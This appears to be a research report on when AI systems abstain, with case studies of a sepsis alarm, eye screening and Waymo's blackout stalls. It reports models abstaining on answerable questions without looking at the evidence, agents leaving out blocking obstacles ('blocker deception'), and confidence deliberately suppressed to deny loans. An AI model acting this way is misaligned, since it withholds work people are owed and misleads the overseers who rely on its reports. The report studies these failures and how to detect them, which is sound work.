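| GPT-6 Sol | 88 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 27 | 11 |

GPT-6 Astra was right in 98% of the attempts it answered, but it answered only 51 of 123. GPT-6 Sol made 24 more errors and abstained 62 fewer times. Under Chow's rule, which weighs errors against abstentions, Astra is the better choice of the two if an abstention is less than 24/62, or about 39%, as bad as an error. Astra is probably better for a map used to decide where to evacuate people before a flood, while Sol would be more useful for a first survey that an expert will check anyway. GPT-6.1 Terra is a poor choice however errors and abstentions are weighted, because Astra gave more right answers, fewer wrong ones and fewer abstentions than Terra.

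The three cautious models often abstained without weighing the evidence. On the recognition questions, they typically used their tools two or three times before abstaining, mostly without opening an image, and five to ten times before answering. Astra declined 25 recognition questions on all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. The images therefore contained enough evidence for at least those 12 questions, and Astra stopped before finding it.

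Users cannot tell such abstentions from justified ones. A doctor who reads "insufficient evidence" may conclude that the scan is inconclusive and order another, even though the model never opened the first scan. A record of what the model examined before it declined would let users tell the difference. The benchmark's scoring did not encourage these unjustified abstentions, since it counts an abstention on an answerable question as wrong.

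### Agents that leave out an obstacle

An agent can also fail to abstain on part of a task. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to summarise kidney function in patients from three clinics, and one clinic's file is missing. The agent could stop, or it could summarise the other two and report the gap. If it instead presents a summary of two clinics as covering all three, every number may be correct, so a threshold on the confidence of each number would not detect the omission.

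OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that, in two tests, the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls the omissions "blocker deception". Although the name suggests concealment, an unintentional omission would also mislead a doctor who relies on the agent's summary.

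The incentive to guess may extend to such tasks. A grader who sees only the finished summary may prefer one that looks complete to one that admits a gap, much as an ordinary benchmark rewards a guess over "I don't know". Some tests now let agents stop. In one that Artificial Analysis runs on simulated office projects, the agent can abandon a task by giving a reason, such as a missing required input, but the instructions warn against doing so merely because the task is hard. That option covers tasks that are impossible as a whole, but an agent that can complete two thirds of the work still has to report the missing third in its summary.

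OpenAI has added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce these omissions. Software can also check for some obstacles without relying on the agent's account. For example, it can compare the files a task requires with the files the agent opened, and flag the summary if the agent did not open one clinic's file.

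## What happens after a system abstains in practice?

When a system abstains, it avoids giving a wrong answer, but the patient or passenger still needs a decision. The fallback determines how good that decision is and how long it takes. This has been publicly documented in three deployments: a sepsis alarm in Californian hospitals, eye screening in Thai clinics, and robotaxis in San Francisco.

### A sepsis alarm with an "indeterminate" label

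Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works better the earlier it starts. Many hospitals run software that checks patients' records and alerts staff when sepsis looks likely, but frequent false alarms lead staff to ignore it. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presented COMPOSER, a system that abstains on unfamiliar patients.

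Every hour, COMPOSER takes 40 variables from a patient's record, such as heart rate, temperature and blood test results, and gives less weight to older measurements. A neural network compresses these into a short list of numbers. The system then compares the list with two stored collections of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. For each collection it computes

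*p* = share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new one.

If *p* is 5% or less for both collections, the system labels the hour "indeterminate" and gives no risk score. Suppose each collection holds 1,000 examples, and 30 of the septic examples and 10 of the non-septic ones are as unusual as the new patient. Then *p* is 3% for the first collection and 1% for the second, so the system abstains.

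This test of whether a patient is familiar uses the rank argument behind conformal prediction. If the collections of stored examples were random samples of past patients, the system would abstain on at most about 5% of similar new cases. But it abstained on 14% to 25% of hours, depending on the hospital and department. The developers had picked the examples by how much data was missing and how large the model's errors on them were, using the cut-offs that best detected sepsis. An hour with many missing measurements can therefore fail the test even if such hours are common.

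Shashikumar and colleagues trained and tested COMPOSER on records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments in two US hospital systems. It abstained on roughly 20% of hours without sepsis and 8% of hours with it. If 300 of 10,000 hours involved sepsis, COMPOSER would abstain on 24 of them and on 1,940 of the others. About 1.2% of the abstentions would involve sepsis, compared with 3.4% of the hours that received a score. Abstaining was rarely final, because COMPOSER tried again an hour later. In a typical group, it abstained on every septic hour for only about 1% of patients with sepsis.

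COMPOSER raised 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models. In intensive care at the second hospital system, it raised 0.043 false alarms per patient per hour, compared with 0.296 for an ordinary neural network with the same inputs. For a 20-bed unit, that is a drop from about six an hour to fewer than one. But COMPOSER also weights old measurements differently and was trained differently, so the whole reduction can't be attributed to abstention. The published figures are also hard to reconcile, because the share of alarms that were correct barely changed, at 23.0% for the ordinary network and 24.3% for COMPOSER. If both measures counted the same alarms, true alarms would have fallen almost as steeply as false ones, so the researchers probably calculated the two measures on different bases.

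Shashikumar and colleagues write that it is "not readily obvious" how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from a low-risk one. They suggest splitting the "indeterminate" label by cause. If too many measurements are missing, for example, the software could recommend more blood tests. They also suggest tracking the abstention rate from week to week and retraining the model if it rises.

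### What happened to the patients

COMPOSER began running in two emergency departments in San Diego on 7 December 2022. When its sepsis risk score passed a threshold, an alert appeared as a nurse opened the patient's chart. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the two years before the launch with 1,152 from the five months after it. They also used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened in those five months without the alerts.

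| Outcome | Before | Expected after, without alerts | Actual after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Average worsening in organ function score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |
| Transferred to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

The estimated reduction in mortality was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives in five months. More than half of that reduction comes from the statistical model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen, which is plausible because sepsis patients tend to do worse in winter and most of the five months were in winter. The raw fall was from 10.3% to 9.5%, and chance alone would produce a fall that large about four times in ten. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals, the one that mainly serves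 poorer patients.

Better care is a likely reason for fewer deaths. Nurses answered over half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. For an 80-year-old man with typical scores, the expected time from arrival to antibiotics was 7.7 hours if the nurse chose that response and 14.5 hours if the nurse chose "no infection suspected". Part of that difference must reflect how ill the patients looked, since nurses are more likely to call a doctor about patients who would have received antibiotics quickly anyway.

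These results don't isolate the effect of abstaining, because the study compared the whole package with no alerts, and the package included months of staff training, regular feedback to nurses and a new way to message doctors. No group of patients had the same model with the indeterminate label switched off. The alert fired only for high scores, so nurses received no alert for either an indeterminate hour or a low-risk hour. Abstaining may have helped indirectly, by keeping false alarms rare enough for nurses to take the remaining alerts seriously. They received only 1.65 alerts each per month and left about 6% of them unanswered. Testing that explanation would take a trial of the same model with and without abstention. The study also didn't follow patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received antibiotics they didn't need.

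### Looking for more information before deciding

In 2024 the hospitals added doctors' and nurses' written notes as a second source of evidence for the system. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which uses the notes when the risk score is between 0.5 and 0.75. A language model extracts symptoms from the notes, and separate calculators use them to rank sepsis against conditions that resemble it. The alert then fires only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely explanations and the notes suggest a bacterial infection. If the score is above 0.75, the alert fires regardless of the notes.

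| Emergency patients, May to June 2024 | COMPOSER | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of septic cases detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient per hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

Using the notes removed three quarters of the false alarms without lowering the share of septic cases detected. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of the remaining false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so a visit from a doctor would probably have been worthwhile for many of them.

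In this second step, the published design sends only ambiguous patients to the language model. It labels unfamiliar patients indeterminate and does not send them, although notes might also help with a patient who is indeterminate because blood results are missing.

*Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) reports that staff answered 25% to 30% of alerts with "no infection suspected" before the switch to the new version and 18% to 22% after it. The time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The study counted about twice as many alerts per month after the switch (1,978 in eight months) as before it (2,539 in 20 months), so staff probably dismissed more alerts per month even though the share they dismissed fell.

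### Rejected photographs in Thai eye clinics

When COMPOSER abstained on a patient in the San Diego hospitals, nurses and doctors were still nearby. In Thailand, an abstention by an eye-screening model could make a patient miss a day's work. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand had 200 retina specialists for about 4.5 million people with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. Google supplied eleven clinics with the model, which could, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

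In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in Thailand who used the system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. They found a conflict between the image quality the model required and what the clinics could produce. Its developers had set it to reject poor photographs to keep its accuracy high. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poorly lit rooms, and the model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), an article in MIT Technology Review. The rate seems to have varied widely, with a range of 8% to 39% reported in *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician.

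At first, patients whose photographs the model rejected were automatically referred to an eye specialist at another clinic on another day. This was worse for them than the old routine, in which a specialist would have looked at the same photograph and the patient would have travelled only if it showed a problem or was truly unreadable. Nurses were frustrated when the model rejected pictures that looked healthy to them, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the researchers changed the rule during the study, so that eye specialists reviewed rejected images alongside the patient's records before anyone made a referral. The model still abstained on the same photographs, but fewer patients travelled unnecessarily.

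Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the system's accuracy in the same programme. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, they followed 7,651 patients at nine clinics, with specialists checking every image as a precaution. The model detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases and the specialists 84.8%, so the model was at least as good as the fallback at reading images. Of the patients, 31.5% were referred, but that figure combines referrals for disease, poor vision and unreadable images, so it doesn't show how many came from abstentions.

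In later screening in India, where Google's system has examined more than 600,000 people, staff take up to three photographs of each eye. If none is readable, they widen the pupils with eye drops and try again, and refer the patient only if that fails too. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked one photograph from each of 4,537 randomly sampled patients across 45 sites. The model classed 20.9% of the photographs as unreadable for diabetic eye disease, while panels of three eye doctors classed 13.1% as unreadable. The model therefore rejected at least 351 photographs that the doctors could read.

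Some of those rejections may be justified. Brant and colleagues say that the developers set the quality threshold high to protect accuracy, and every patient in the sample with severe disease would have been referred. The model understaged four of them, but still rated their disease severe enough to refer. A clinic with few specialists might prefer a looser threshold, which the system allows in principle.

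The model abstained more often for older patients, rejecting photographs from 32.5% of people over 60 and 14.9% of younger people. Brant and colleagues suggest that cloudy eyes and pupils that don't widen fully may be the reason. Better lighting won't fix either problem, and an older person with a cloudy lens may need an eye doctor anyway. But at the same threshold, a clinic with mostly elderly patients would need about twice as many follow-up appointments as one with mostly younger patients.

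### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

Abstentions arrived at a fairly steady rate in the eye clinics, but many came at once from Waymo's driverless cars on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases, a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for a reply. The employee doesn't steer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote staff answer specific requests and that the car can reject their advice.

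The cars handled the first hours without notable trouble, according to Waymo (2026) in a filing to California's utilities regulator. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual number, and replies slowed. Some cars waited at dark junctions for a reply, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began to park the cars or recall them to depots.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published within days of the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

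Waymo disputes that the stop count measures its effect on traffic. Some of the stops had other causes, such as erratic drivers or ordinary queues. The company also says nobody can be certain that a car needed the help it got without an expert review of each stop. These objections are fair, and they mean that dividing 1,593 stops by 7,000 crossings would not give a failure rate. But Waymo holds the records that could show how many stops were due to unanswered requests. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported that the company had at first declined to give the regulator even the total, citing trade secrets. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo would not say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

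According to SFCTA, San Francisco's transportation authority, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, which fits Waymo's figures. SFCTA also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but only 829 were in the area, so that figure seems to count stops rather than cars.

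The second fallback, a Waymo hotline that emergency crews can call when a car blocks them, was overloaded along with the first. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times that day and that emergency staff once waited on hold for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, and a Waymo official conceded that the company had not performed well on this.

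### Why a fallback sized for normal days fails

A short calculation shows how a generous fallback can fail. The request rates are invented, because Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven companies that answered a US senator's questions disclosed how often remote staff intervene. The staffing is realistic, since Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43.

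Suppose a company has 800 cars in a city and 20 remote staff. Each request takes half a minute, so the staff can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each car asks for help once an hour, which makes about 13 requests a minute. If the cars need help independently, the chance of more than 40 requests in a given minute is about one in a billion. The company might reasonably conclude that it has too many staff.

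In a blackout, each moving car reaches a dark junction and asks for confirmation every five minutes. If none of the 800 cars had to wait, they would make 800/5 = 160 requests a minute, four times the 40 that staff can answer. Waiting cars make no new requests, so the queue grows until 600 cars are waiting and the 200 still moving make only 200/5 = 40 requests a minute. At 40 answers a minute, each car then waits 600/40 = 15 minutes.

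| Situation | Requests a minute if nobody waits | Answers a minute | Cars waiting | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 13 | 40 | almost none | almost none |
| Blackout | 160 | 40 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Blackout, twice the staff | 160 | 80 | 400 | 5 minutes |
| Blackout, cars ask at one dark junction in eight | 20 | 40 | almost none | almost none |

Cutting the number of requests works better than doubling the staff, which still leaves half the fleet stuck. The requests can be cut because they all have the same cause. Hundreds of cars each requested help with a dark traffic signal, and a single message that the power was out would have given all of them much of the answer.

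Waymo's main fixes follow this logic. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an internal alert, so staff can act before the queue builds up. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early deployment, when the fleet was smaller. In the terms used for other abstaining systems, Waymo has raised the answer rate during blackouts. This lowers the risk of blocking a junction but raises the risk of crossing it wrongly, so it is an improvement only if the cars judge dark junctions well without help. The company has also promised to keep a line permanently open for emergency services during large-scale events, which would stop one queue from blocking the other.

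Hospitals face the same problem on a smaller scale. If a laboratory analyser breaks down, a sepsis predictor may lose the same blood results for every patient and label many patients indeterminate within the hour. A software update that changes how records store kidney results could send fifty unusual doses the next day to a pharmacist who can handle only five. Distribution shift tends to cause abstentions in clusters, so the average abstention rate is a poor guide to how many staff a fallback needs. The theory of asking for help avoids this difficulty by assuming a mentor who always answers immediately.

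A safe default matters more when help may be late. Stopping is a reasonable default for one robotaxi on a quiet street but a poor one for hundreds in the path of fire engines.

### How people respond to a flag

Even when a person is available, the flag has to lead to a better decision than the person would have made without it. Shashikumar and colleagues cite some evidence that it can, from an experiment in which a message that a case was unusual helped people notice and correct a model's mistakes. Staff who see only a low score may be reassured by it, even if the score is low because half the measurements are missing.

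The information shown with the flag also matters. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2022), Bondi and colleagues tested different messages on people classifying wildlife photographs that an AI system had deferred to them. People did best when they knew that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. A doubtful prediction can lead a person towards the wrong answer even with a warning attached. This is a reason to avoid the common design of showing the system's best guess with a low confidence score, at least when the person can judge the case independently. The Thai nurses could often do so, but a doctor facing an unfamiliar drug interaction may need whatever information the model has.

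The way a language model words its doubt affects how much people rely on its answers. Kim and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "it's not clear" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. First-person doubt reduced reliance on wrong answers but did not eliminate it, so stating doubt is a weaker safeguard than withholding the answer.

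Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging which answers to trust. A developer who finds that a model's internal confidence is well calibrated therefore still has to check that the text people read conveys it accurately.

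In most of these experiments, volunteers answered a series of questions with little at stake. Staff who see a flag every day may behave differently, particularly if most flags are unnecessary. The Thai nurses came to treat rejections as obstacles and tried to get round them. In San Diego, most nurses kept responding to alerts through the first five months, but alerts were rare, and Boussina and colleagues say the effect needs longer follow-up.

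### Uncertainty as an excuse

Abstention also gives an operator a respectable reason to turn someone away. Rabanser and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, describe how a dishonest institution could exploit this. A bank might train its model to report confidence below the bank's threshold for applicants from a certain district. The model would still predict correctly whether they would repay, so a test of its accuracy would not reveal the manipulation. The applicants would get a slow manual review or no loan, and the bank could say that it was only being careful.

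Their defence relies on calibration. If a model states 60% confidence for a group of applicants and is right about 95% of them, someone may have suppressed its confidence. An auditor can look for such gaps in a set of labelled cases. The bank could still show the auditor one set of confidence scores and use another on customers. To prevent this, the method adds a cryptographic proof that the scores come from the model in use, without revealing the model.

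The audit needs enough labelled cases from the people affected. Suppose the auditor has only five from the district and the model is right about all of them. If its stated 60% confidence were accurate, it would still get all five right 8% of the time. With ten cases, the chance of getting them all right drops to 0.6%. Smaller distortions take more cases to detect, and a bank that knows which cases the auditor holds could target other applicants.

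A calibration check also can't show whether uncertainty was avoidable. If a bank never collects data about a district, its model will correctly report high uncertainty about the people who live there, and the bank will pass the audit while turning them away. A hospital that abstains on every patient with a rare disease and never records how they fared will pass too. An auditor would also have to look at the answer rate for each group and ask what the operator has done to raise the low ones.
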